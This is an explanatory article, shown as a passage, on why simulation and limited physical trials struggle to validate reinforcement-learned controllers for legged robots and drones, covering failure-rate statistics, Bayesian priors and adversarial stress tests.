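# Limits of simulation and testing for validating reinforcement-learned robot behaviour

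## How learned robot controllers are trained and tested

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A training program tries out movements, gives the results a numerical score, and adjusts the controller to make high-scoring movements more likely. Engineers use it for robots that walk, fly or handle objects. The resulting controller, called a policy, is a neural network that maps what the robot senses to what its motors do. Nearly all training happens in a simulator, because a physical robot would take far too long to train and would break many times. Much of the evidence that a finished policy is safe also comes from a simulator, with a limited number of physical trials added. The robot's maker and anyone who has to approve its use need to know how much this evidence can establish about the robot at work.

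Four-legged inspection robots illustrate the path from training to release. Spot, built by the American company Boston Dynamics, inspects factories, nuclear plants being decommissioned and arctic mines. For a long time, a conventional program controlled its legs using model predictive control, which forecasts the robot's motion under dozens of possible step sequences and carries out the one with the best score. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes how the company added a learned policy that works alongside a model-based controller in Spot's software version 4.0. The Swiss company ANYbotics makes a similar robot, ANYmal, which learns entirely in simulation, according to the company's *Superior Robot Mobility Where AI Meets the Real World*. Researchers have published a training recipe for ANYmal in some detail.

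### Training in the simulator

The formal vocabulary is small, and Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, set it out. The state is the full configuration of the robot and its surroundings at one instant. The robot has no direct access to the state and works from observations, the readings of its sensors. An action is a command to the motors, and a reward is a number that scores each step. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

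E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021), the observations for the ANYmal robot are the body's speed and rotation, the direction of gravity, the joint positions and speeds, the previous action, and 108 measurements of the surrounding terrain. Fifty times a second, the policy outputs a desired position for every joint, which a simple conventional controller converts into motor torque. The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. The main terms reward following the commanded speed and direction, and others subtract points for high torque, jerky motion and knocks against the legs.

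About 4,000 simulated copies of the robot train at once on a single graphics processor. Each copy follows the current policy for roughly half a second, then the training algorithm uses the pooled results to adjust the network's weights. This cycle repeats 1,500 times, for a total of some 830 hours of simulated walking. Rudin and colleagues trained a policy for rough ground this way in under twenty minutes, whereas earlier policies for difficult terrain had taken between 12 and 120 hours. The set-up has changed little since, and papers from 2026 commonly use 4,096 parallel copies.

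An episode, or rollout, is one run from a starting condition to a fixed end or a failure. In the ANYmal recipe, an episode lasts at most 20 seconds, and the simulator resets the robot early if it falls or its body touches the ground. Otherwise, a fallen robot would fill the training data with experience of lying on its side. The early reset also discourages falling, because the robot receives no further reward. In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also added an explicit penalty when training a humanoid. Termination has a weight of −200 in their reward, compared with 3 for each component of the commanded speed.

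Ending training episodes when the robot falls creates a safety problem. The policy gets almost no practice in what comes next, so its motor commands on the ground are unpredictable. It needs separate training to get up again. A test that ends at the same point records the fall but not where the robot landed or whether its legs hit someone nearby.

### Domain randomisation and the sim-to-real gap

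A simulator never matches the real machine exactly, so engineers usually use domain randomisation, varying the simulator's physics, noise and disturbances at random during training so that the policy learns to tolerate differences. Rudin and colleagues chose the ground friction for each simulated ANYmal uniformly at random between 0.5 and 1.25, added sensor noise based on measurements from the real robot, and pushed the body every 10 seconds, changing its speed by up to 1 metre per second. Chen and colleagues also varied trunk mass, joint stiffness and damping, terrain roughness and starting posture.

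Engineers choose these ranges, which may not match the conditions where the robot will work. A greasy floor, for example, can have friction well below 0.5, and sampling evenly between two limits doesn't reflect how often a given floor is wet. The mix of conditions also changes during training. In the ANYmal recipe, a robot that walks off the edge of its practice terrain starts the next episode on harder terrain, with steps that grow from 5 to 20 centimetres. Boston Dynamics ran more than a million simulations with random stair dimensions, roughness and friction, and claims only that the resulting policy works better on average across those simulated environments. The new policy could still be worse in some conditions.

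The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what happens in the simulator and what happens to the real robot under the same conditions. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two kinds. The "reality gap" is the mismatch between the two environments, which comes from simplified contact, batteries, wear and many other sources. The "performance gap" is the absolute difference between a single policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, provided the policy tolerates the mismatch. It can also be large when the reality gap is small, if training settles on a movement that scores well only because of an error in the simulator.

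The performance gap is a crude measure of safety. Return comes mostly from ordinary walking, so if falls are rare in both simulation and reality, a policy could get nearly the same average return in each and still fall several times as often in one of them.

### Why nobody can approve a policy by reading it

With a conventional controller, an engineer can open the program, find the rule for a slipping foot and check whether it covers a wet ramp. Boston Dynamics describes such systems as typically intuitive and debuggable. A learned policy consists of the network's weights, a long table of numbers with no human-readable source code, and each motor command depends on a great many of them at once. Engineers can still read the reward function and the randomisation ranges, but these document what they asked for, and the trained behaviour can differ from it.

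Repairs are hard to confine to one situation for the same reason. Retraining the policy for one awkward staircase changes weights that it also uses on flat floors. The older Spot controller had this problem too, since changing how it scored candidate plans could make it perform worse elsewhere. Engineers can run either controller and watch what it does, but they have few other ways to check the learned policy.

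### The test campaign as a chain

A test campaign starts with the operating conditions, which are everything outside the policy that varies in use, including ground, payload, lighting, people, wear, commands and sensor error. The maker's written statement of the conditions in which the robot is meant to work is called its operational design domain, a term from automated road vehicles. For an inspection robot, it might list stair heights, floor surfaces, slopes and the presence of workers. If nobody thinks to include a film of coolant on a steel grating, testers are unlikely to consider it later.

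Testers then draw test cases from the domain. To estimate how often the robot will fail in service, they have to sample from the nominal distribution, which is how often each condition is expected to occur in use. If they misjudge how often floors will be wet, for example, every estimate based on that distribution will be skewed. Testers may instead want to find a limit rather than a failure rate. Boston Dynamics, for example, lowered the friction step by step to find the slipperiest surface that Spot could reliably cross.

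Boston Dynamics compared the new policy with the production controller in simulation, both in particular problem scenarios and in hundreds of others where the production controller already did well. An error in the simulator can hide falls that would happen on the real robot, or produce falls that would not. A policy that met the company's standard went to an internal fleet of Spots, which operates around the clock for a combined total of more than 2,000 hours a week, indoors and outdoors, on various stairs and floors and in simulated weather. Few developers have such a fleet, and physical trials are often too few or too similar to expose the simulator's errors.

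Testers then count the failures, which are outcomes that the test treats as unsafe, such as a fall, a collision or excessive force. If they settle the definition of failure after seeing the results, they can make almost any policy pass. The last step is to draw a conclusion, and the most common mistake is to apply it to a robot or site that the tests didn't cover.

Engineers also recreate falls from the Spot fleet in simulation, add them to either the training set or the evaluation set, and retrain the policy. Falls with causes that the simulator cannot reproduce are left out of both sets, and a fall used for training can no longer test the policy on an unseen case. Boston Dynamics reports that Spot is now less likely to fall but gives no fall rate for the new policy. Its figure of hundreds of hours between falls refers to the older controller.

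### What a test result is about

The quantity that most campaigns are after is the failure probability, the chance that an episode drawn from a stated distribution of conditions ends in failure:

p = Σ P(x) · F(π, x).

Here x is one complete set of conditions for an episode, including noise and pushes, and P(x) is the probability of those conditions occurring. π is the policy, and F equals 1 if the episode ends in failure and 0 otherwise. When testers draw episodes from P, the fraction that end in failure estimates p. A result applies only to the policy, conditions and definition of failure used in the test, because changing any of them changes p.

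Test results apply only to a policy as it was tested, including its settings. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a robot that runs the same weights at a different control rate, or with a longer or shorter history of observations, is a different system for the purpose of evaluation. A software update that retrains the network certainly creates a different system, and old test results are then at most a hint of how it will behave.

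The definition of failure affects the results just as much. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026), two policies each took a legged robot up and down a staircase 50 times. One knocked the robot's lower legs against the stairs in 33 of the 50 trials, and the other in none. A test that counts only falls would not record that difference. *Neuromorphic Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion Control on Uneven Terrain* (2026) uses an explicit rule from earlier work that the robot must travel five metres within 30 seconds without falling, so a robot that is too slow counts as a failure, as does one that falls.

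The success rate also depends on which trials are counted. *ReLoco* (2026) reports 47 kicks to a standing humanoid. Five did not knock it down, eight triggered the hardware's protective shutdown, and 34 caused falls from which the robot got up every time. The policy succeeded in 100% of the falls where it stayed active. An operator who only needs the robot standing after a kick would count all 47 trials, which gives a success rate of 83% (39 of 47).

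Episode length is easy to overlook when reading fall rates. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) reports 21 falls in 1,024 simulated runs of 30 seconds, which is 2.1% of runs, or about one fall every 24 minutes of simulated time.

### Present practice

*CG-MuTra* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a fair example of how researchers test learned policies in 2026. The team trained a humanoid to get up after a fall and walk on, using 4,096 parallel simulated robots and domain randomisation. In the first version of the work, an attempt counted as a success if the robot's body rose above 0.72 metres for at least one second and the robot then kept its balance for at least five seconds. The team ran 1,000 simulated episodes on each terrain, and the policy succeeded in 99.8% on flat ground and 88.6% on a 15-degree slope. They also ran ten trials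 with the real robot on each of five terrains. It succeeded in all ten on an indoor floor, eight on a 15-degree slope and seven on a 20-degree slope, and in 42 of the 50 trials overall.

A revised version, which renames the policy UniReLo, includes far more simulation. It tests each method in 12,000 episodes, with 200 trials for each combination of three starting postures and four terrains, repeated for five training runs. Average success across the five trained networks ranges from 98.0% on flat ground to 89.2% on the 15-degree slope, but the physical robot carries only one of those networks. The hardware test is also more demanding, since the robot must now get up, resume walking on command and not fall again. However, the revised version shows the hardware results as picture sequences and speed curves, without a success rate or a number of trials, so the physical trials can no longer be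 counted.

This imbalance between simulated and real testing is common. Chen and colleagues replayed their policy in two further simulators before putting it on a robot. They then hit the real robot with a 10-kilogram ball dropped from 1.3 metres, and had it walk and run over gravel, grass slopes and speed bumps, again without giving trial counts. The humanoid study with 1,024 simulated runs demonstrated walking on hardware in one continuous run. Real-world testing of robot arms is also limited. *PhAIL* (2026) surveys 13 papers on policies that handle objects using camera images and written instructions, many of which learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. The papers typically ran 10 to 20 real trials per condition, and none gave a confidence interval.

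A few physical trials can reverse a ranking made in simulation. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two policies for a small four-legged robot, one trained with a penalty on energy use and one without. The policy without the penalty reached harder terrain in simulation, but it failed all five attempts on a real course with platforms of 10 and 20 centimetres and a downhill ramp. The policy with the penalty completed four of five. Five attempts are enough to reveal a difference that large, but they are of little use for testing a robot that falls once in several hundred hours. Falls at that rate would occur a few times a week in the Spot fleet, which runs for 2,000 hours a week, and might never occur in a university laboratory's tests.

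## How many failure-free trials a low failure rate requires

The number of trials that a safety claim needs follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a policy has failure probability p and that testers run n independent episodes, meaning that the outcome of one tells them nothing about the next. The policy passes a single episode with probability 1 − p, and passes all of them with probability

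(1 − p)ⁿ.

If this value is large, a clean record is weak evidence, because a policy that fails with probability p would often produce one anyway. For 95% confidence, testers choose n so that the value is at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Showing with 95% confidence that the policy fails at most once in 1,000 episodes requires 2,995 episodes without a failure, and showing that it fails at most once in 10,000 requires 29,956. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the approximation becomes 4.6.

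The rule also works in reverse. After n failure-free episodes, the failure probability could still be as high as about 3/n. For very small n, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure, so a humanoid that gets up in all ten trials on an indoor floor could still fail 26% of the time. Tests of ordinary size can easily miss rare failures. A simulated humanoid at the AI company DeepMind failed once in 110,000 episodes, and a policy with that failure probability would pass a 2,995-episode test 97% of the time.

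*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" in a bound means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is different from a 95% probability that the robot meets the bound. That probability also depends on what was known about the robot before the test.

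The test can also reject good policies. A policy that is ten times better than a 1-in-1,000 target still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 episodes. Testers can allow for one failure, but they then need about 4,740 episodes. They have to decide this before they start, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad policy extra chances to pass.

### From episodes to operating hours

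For a robot that works continuously, a failure rate per hour is more useful. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), so 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ requires about 3/λ hours without a dangerous failure. For a target of one dangerous failure per million hours, that is 3 million hours. This target is not especially strict, because 1,000 robots working around the clock would still have about nine such failures a year.

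A single robot would need 342 years. Boston Dynamics' test fleet, at 2,000 hours a week, would need about 29 years, and the policy could not change during that time. In simulation, 4,096 copies running at real-time speed would finish in about 730 hours, or a month. That speed is realistic, since at the pace of the ANYmal training run, which included learning, the test would take about 50 days on one graphics processor.

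A developer who wants evidence for such a low rate before release therefore has to use a simulator. However, the 3 million hours then bound only the failure rate in the simulator. If oil on real floors causes one dangerous failure every 100,000 hours and the simulator has no oil, the policy could pass the test and still fail ten times as often as the target allows. More simulated hours would not reveal the problem. Paired trials, which run the same condition on the real robot and in the simulator, can check the simulator's accuracy, but the number of physical runs limits how well they can do so.

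Splitting the hours into short episodes can also miss failures that take longer to develop. Three million hours is 360 million episodes of 30 seconds, each with a freshly reset robot. Motors that overheat after 20 minutes of climbing stairs never get hot in such a test, unless testers start some episodes with hot motors.

### Counting failures when they are common

Many current learned policies fail often enough for testers to estimate the failure rate directly. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* reports 21 falls in 1,024 simulated 30-second runs, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1% for the chance of a fall per run. The observed rate is about 2.5 falls per simulated hour, with an interval of roughly 1.6 to 3.7.

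The relative error is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of failures testers see. With 21 falls, it is a little over 40%. Reducing it to 20% would take nearly 100 falls, or about 39 simulated hours at this rate.

The interval accounts only for chance in those 1,024 runs. It applies to the test commands, which reached 3 metres per second forwards and turns of about half a revolution per second. A warehouse robot would probably get gentler commands. On a different task, with slaloms and tight curves between target points, *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* reports falls in 4.2% of runs. A variant with one component trained differently fell in 10.2% of the velocity-tracking runs. The gap between the two versions on that task is too wide to be explained by chance in the test runs, but the comparison includes no repeated training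 runs, so chance in training may account for some of it.

In a separate test of forward speed in the same work, three policies each ran 1,024 times for five seconds at a commanded 3 metres per second, with a fall rate of 0.0%. That is only 1.4 hours per policy, so the true rate at this speed could still be as high as two falls per hour.

### What weakens the count

The 3/p rule counts independent trials, and simulated episodes are often less independent than they look. If testers run 100 episodes on each of 30 simulated staircases, and the staircase largely decides the outcome, the 3,000 episodes amount to something closer to 30 trials. A failure-free record then rules out only failure probabilities above about 10%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this problem for autonomous vehicles, treating each mile as one test. Failures increase the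 amount of driving needed to reach a given confidence, and consecutive failures increase it further. This is plausibly because consecutive failures suggest that neighbouring miles share a cause, in which case a long run of failure-free miles is also weaker evidence of reliability.

Testers need a separate count of failure-free trials for each condition in which they claim a low failure rate. A policy that fails 5% of the time on wet gratings can still meet an overall target of 1 failure in 1,000 if wet gratings make up only 1% of episodes, because they then add only 1 failure per 2,000 episodes. At a site that is mostly wet gratings, the same policy would fail far more often than the target allows. To claim a rate of 1 in 1,000 for each of 20 conditions, testers need about 60,000 failure-free episodes in total. If they want 95% confidence that all 20 claims hold at once, that number roughly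 doubles, because each claim then needs 99.75% confidence.

Choosing a network by its test results can also make it look more reliable than it is. Training programs save copies of the network at intervals, called checkpoints, and engineers usually release the one with the best test results. Suppose that 20 checkpoints each fail in an average of 3 episodes per 1,000, and that each is tested on 1,000 episodes. Each checkpoint has a 5% chance of finishing with no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 64%. The engineers would then release that checkpoint with a record that seems to support a failure probability below 3 in 1,000. They can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint first and then testing it on new episodes, though this requires more testing.

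Retraining does the most damage to a count of failure-free trials, because the count has to start again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that repairing an ordinary program can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be than the old one. They saw no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. The problem is more serious for a neural network, because repairs are so hard to confine to the behaviour being fixed.

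A policy retrained after each failure should fail less and less often, and software engineers use reliability growth models to extrapolate from this kind of improvement. But the gains shrink quickly, because frequent faults show up early and those that remain are rare and slow to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

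### The classic impossibility arguments

Engineers met these numbers long before they had learned policies to test. Civil aircraft have a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical equipment, and in the early 1990s the industry was putting more and more of that equipment under software control. Littlewood and Strigini asked what a period of perfect operation says about the future. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, they derived the probability that a program with t₀ clean hours behind it will run for another t hours without failure:

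t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. To be 95% sure of the next 1,000 hours, the observer would need 19,000 failure-free hours. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. To conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, the observer essentially has to believe it before the test starts.

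In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. A single test system would take more than a million years on average to fail once, and 10,000 systems running in parallel would take 114 years. They thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten systems. Parallel simulation has removed that limit, but 4,096 simulated copies running in real time would still take about 280 years on average to produce the first failure.

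Butler and Finelli also argued that testing redundant components separately does not avoid the need for long tests. Suppose a robot has two controllers, either of which can prevent a fall, and each fails once in 1,000 episodes. If their failures were independent, both would fail together only once in a million episodes, and a few thousand tests of each might be enough. But joint failures would be so rare that testing for independence takes as long as testing the whole system. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program were run on a million test inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two policies trained in the same simulator also have a reason to fail together, because both have learned from that simulator's errors.

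Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that demonstrating a road vehicle's reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of test-driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The lower end follows from the 3/p rule. American traffic kills slightly more than one person per 100 million miles, so showing that a vehicle matches human drivers takes somewhat under 300 million miles without a death. Their best-known figure, 8.8 billion miles, is the distance needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%, which requires data on nearly 100 deaths. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 400 years to drive that far.

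Derek Jones criticised the choice of 100 cars in a December 2025 exchange on a system safety mailing list, pointing out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that this answers a different question. Kalra and Paddock asked whether a vehicle is safe enough to allow on the roads in large numbers, and Jones's 100,000 cars would already be there. The same is true of robots, because makers can learn a great deal from the robots they have sold, but by then the people working near those robots are bearing the risk.

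The lowest failure rate that can be validated depends on the system, the evidence available and the confidence required. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. They accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but argued that the main doubt is then whether the test set-up is trustworthy, including the "oracle", the part that decides whether a run has passed. In a robot simulator, the oracle might be a few lines of code that compare the height of the robot's body with a threshold. If that code misses hard collisions in which the robot stays upright, it will count those runs as passes throughout all 3 million hours of testing.

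### Lowering the number with prior evidence

The 3/p rule is too pessimistic because it includes no prior knowledge of the robot. A maker has usually analysed the design, tested the parts and added protective functions before the trials begin. Bayesian statistics can take this into account by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updating it with the test results. However, few people can justify a complete distribution. When the test has produced no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, so a prior chosen for convenience can produce more confidence than the evidence supports.

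Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking for less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, an assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion. For a test without failures, this distribution has just two points. It places a probability of θ exactly at the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ just above the bound p that the assessor wants to establish. After n clean trials, the confidence that the failure probability is no higher than p is at least

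θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The table applies this formula to a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 episodes, with a goal of 1 in 10,000.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean episodes needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The classical rule requires 2,995 episodes, though "confidence" has a different meaning in that rule. Good prior evidence reduces the testing needed by a factor of two to four, but an assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs slightly more episodes than the classical rule requires. For the target of one dangerous failure per million hours, 90% prior confidence in a rate ten times lower cuts the test from 3 million hours to about 830,000, which would still take a single robot about 95 years of continuous operation.

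The method is vulnerable because an assessor who is confident enough at the start needs no test at all, as the last row shows. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how many similar systems that passed the same checks later proved free of safety faults. Learned robot policies have little such history. Zhao and colleagues prefer to base θ on simple protective functions that work without machine learning, such as a monitor that brings a vehicle to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. They also allow failure-free simulation to raise θ, but θ then depends on the simulator's accuracy, and the developer cannot count the same runs again as trials.

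Strigini, who helped to develop the method, wrote in his 2025 reply that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one could justify beforehand.

### A statistical certificate for a learned policy

Some developers now build the required number of failure-free trials into training. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, train neural controllers for two standard test problems, balancing a pole on a moving cart and flying a four-rotor drone to a target position. Their training method makes random changes to the network's weights and favours those that score well over whole episodes. Once a policy meets every safety limit on its training scenarios, a verification program tests it on new random scenarios. If the program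 finds a violation, it adds that scenario to the training set, training resumes, and the next verification starts from zero.

Curcio and colleagues certify a policy that passes their test as having, with 99% confidence, at most a 1% probability of a violation. A violation means breaking a limit on position, speed, angle or motor force, or scoring below a stated minimum. They do not give the number of test runs, but these settings require at least 459 without a violation. The certificate assumes independent scenarios with starting states drawn evenly from a defined region, the type of disturbance used in the simulator, and a fixed episode length. A 1% violation rate is high for a machine in continuous use, since it would mean 3.6 violations an hour if each episode lasted ten seconds. Certifying a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 46,000 runs without a violation.

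The procedure is still stricter than comparing average scores. Curcio and colleagues trained four reinforcement-learning policies for each problem. All of them ended training with similar average returns, but none passed verification. Their violation probabilities ranged from about 2.6% to 20% for the cart and from 5% to 54% for the drone.

Restarting from zero means that each new policy is judged on its own evidence, but every attempt is another chance for a bad policy to pass by luck. If 50 successive candidates each had a violation probability just above 1%, the chance of at least one passing would be about 40%. Curcio and colleagues describe no correction for this.

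Their results also show how much depends on the simulator. Training starts with a small region of starting states and enlarges it in stages, each with a new verification. When the team tried out first-stage policies, which had passed verification for the smaller region, one failed to stabilise the cart and pole. Neither of the two first-stage drone policies completed its course in a more detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer, and one crashed. The final policies, verified over larger regions, flew the real drone, even in the wind from a powerful fan. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for the move to hardware. That may be right for these two machines, but the first-stage policies had certificates with the same 1% limit and 99% confidence.

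## Why ordinary tests miss failures in learned controllers

Testing a policy on random episodes measures how often it fails in the conditions that testers sample. The results are poor evidence about conditions that almost never appear in the sample, and researchers have found that walking policies that passed every standard test can fail in such conditions.

An ordinary robustness test applies one large disturbance at a time. *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors* (2025) compares controllers for a six-legged robot by the largest sudden change in speed that each survives on flat ground. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) rates a humanoid by the strongest push from which it still recovers 80% of the time. In *RAPTOR* (2025), testers hit a hovering drone from below hard enough to tilt it by more than 90 degrees, and it recovered. They also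 rested a tool on top of it in flight and aimed a strong fan at it. Such tests show how much force a robot can take, but a robot can also fall when every disturbance is small.

### The shape of the failures

The failures that remain after training tend to occur only under narrow combinations of operating conditions. Suppose a robot falls only when friction, payload and sensor error each lie within a particular tenth of their range. If testers choose each value independently and uniformly, they will hit that combination once in 1,000 episodes on average. If the failure depends on five such quantities, they will hit it once in 100,000.

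Harmful disturbances that change during an episode are even harder to find by random testing. For example, a push might change direction at random five times a second, and a robot might fall only if the push lies in the right 45-degree sector at seven successive changes, with the right sector depending on its stride. Random pushes match such a sequence about once in 2.1 million attempts. A 20-second episode contains 94 points where the sequence could start, so roughly one episode in 22,000 ends in a fall. A test of 2,995 episodes, enough to support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000, would have an 87% chance of recording no falls. Changing the push more often doesn't help, because rapid random pushes largely cancel out.

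Random sampling works well when failures are common. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared it with five programs that search for failures, giving each method 12 hours on three simulated tasks. The policies failed in 1.1% to 7.2% of random episodes. On a two-legged walker, random sampling found 8,026 distinct crashes, more than four of the five search programs did. In a driving simulator with 66 settings per test, however, it found 157 crashes, while the best search program averaged 291 but varied widely between runs. All the methods chose the conditions at the start of an episode, so none searched for harmful sequences within one.

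### A trained adversary against a simple walking policy

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, replaced random sampling with an adversary, a second neural network trained by reinforcement learning to make the robot fall. Their first target was a simple policy for a simulated ANYmal robot, trained with open-source code from Rudin and colleagues. The policy had no view of the terrain. The robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second, and the adversary could push its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot.

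The team also ran four standard push tests under the same force limit. One applied a constant random push, and another changed the random push every two seconds. A third always used the maximum force and changed only the direction, and the last gave a single 0.2-second push. None of the four caused a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the adversary made the robot fall every time.

The two results are compatible. No failures in 1,000 trials puts the failure probability below about 0.3%, but only for pushes drawn the same way as the test pushes. The adversary reads the robot's state and can adjust its push at every control step. A push that changes every two seconds cannot keep in time with the robot's stride, so the four tests could not have produced the adversary's sequences however long they ran.

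People also found the weakness hard to exploit. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the same simulated robot with joysticks. The volunteers could push it with up to 100 newtons and override its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, taking an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds to make it fall. For a fairer comparison, the team trained an adversary that had no joint readings and could change its output only five times a second. It took 1.38 seconds on average. The adversary was trained in simulation beforehand, so the comparison is not one of equal effort, but it shows that several hours of testing by knowledgeable people may barely expose a serious weakness.

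### How the adversary learns

The adversary's training maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ · (−aliveₜ + auxₜ) ] − λ · ‖θ₁‖ · ‖θ₂‖ · …

The term aliveₜ equals 1 for as long as the robot has not failed, so the adversary loses a point at every step and gains by causing a failure quickly. The auxiliary reward gives partial credit for trouble short of a fall:

aux = c₁ · g + c₂ · (ω_x² + ω_y²) + c₃ · Σ max(0, |τⱼ|/τ_lim,ⱼ − 1).

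Here g measures tilt, which is −1 when the robot stands upright and rises as it tips over. The ω terms are the speeds at which the body rolls and pitches, and the last sum counts motor torques τⱼ that exceed their limits. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the weights. Rewarding the adversary for partial progress mainly shortens training. Training converged in 240 rounds with all the terms, 650 without the tilt and ω terms, and 720 without the torque term. The adversary still learned to topple the robot when these terms were removed.

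The λ term is a penalty that keeps the disturbance smooth. Each ‖θᵢ‖ is a norm of the weights in one layer of the adversary's network, which limits how much that layer can magnify a change in its input. The product of these norms therefore limits how sharply the network's output can respond to a small change in the robot's state. Without this penalty, the adversary tended to flip between its extreme values, which real sensor errors rarely do.

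Shi and colleagues rewarded an adversary with the negative of the walking policy's own score, but the adversary failed to topple the robot. In their set-up, a fall produced a reward of zero while poor walking brought penalties, so the adversary did better by making the robot walk badly than by making it fall. A search for episodes with a low return can miss falls for the same reason.

### Mild disturbances in combination

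The second target was a much stronger policy, developed by Miki and colleagues and used on a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in real underground environments run by the American defence research agency. This policy measures the terrain, remembers recent observations and rarely fails in the field. The adversary could alter three things:

- the commanded speed, by up to 0.5 metres per second forwards or sideways and 0.5 radians per second in turning;
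- the robot's estimate of its own orientation, by up to 3 degrees;
- the forces on its feet, by up to 15 newtons.

Each of these had a limited rate of change, so it took at least 0.4 seconds to go from one extreme to the other.

For the physical test, Shi and colleagues used only commands and orientation errors, because they could not reproduce the forces accurately on hardware. The attack made the robot lose its balance on flat ground in both simulation and reality, where an emergency stop cut in before the robot could damage itself. When they scaled the orientation errors down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed upright in both. This does not show that 2 degrees is a safe limit, because they only scaled down an existing attack, and an adversary trained from the start with that limit might have found a different one.

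The team then trained a separate adversary for each of the three disturbances and for every combination of them. No adversary limited to commands, orientation errors or foot forces alone could make the robot fall, but every adversary that used two or all three succeeded. Testing each disturbance separately, even with a trained adversary, would have missed these failures.

Terrain can also be part of the combination that causes a failure. On simulated stairs, an adversary that could see the ground turned the robot towards the edge of a step, then used the step to topple it. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot first. A tester who varies stairs and steering commands in separate tests would miss this. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) describes failures across different terrains as understudied and proposes a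 program that searches for terrains on which a controller fails in different ways.

Hardware falls also tend to have several causes. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed a system that reduces the damage when a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, falls. They identified six causes of falls from hardware experiments, then reproduced them in simulation.

| Cause | How the team reproduced it |
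|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Errors 2 to 10 times larger than in training |
| External force | Sudden speed changes of up to 2 m/s forwards or backwards and 1 m/s sideways |
| Foot slip | A sudden 1 m/s sideways or lengthwise movement of the supporting foot |
| Foot trip | Unfamiliar terrain and obstacles up to 15 cm high |
| System delay | Up to 200 milliseconds between sensing and action |
| Dynamic mismatch | Joint stiffness and damping at 0.2 to 3 times normal, and a 10 cm shift in the centre of mass |

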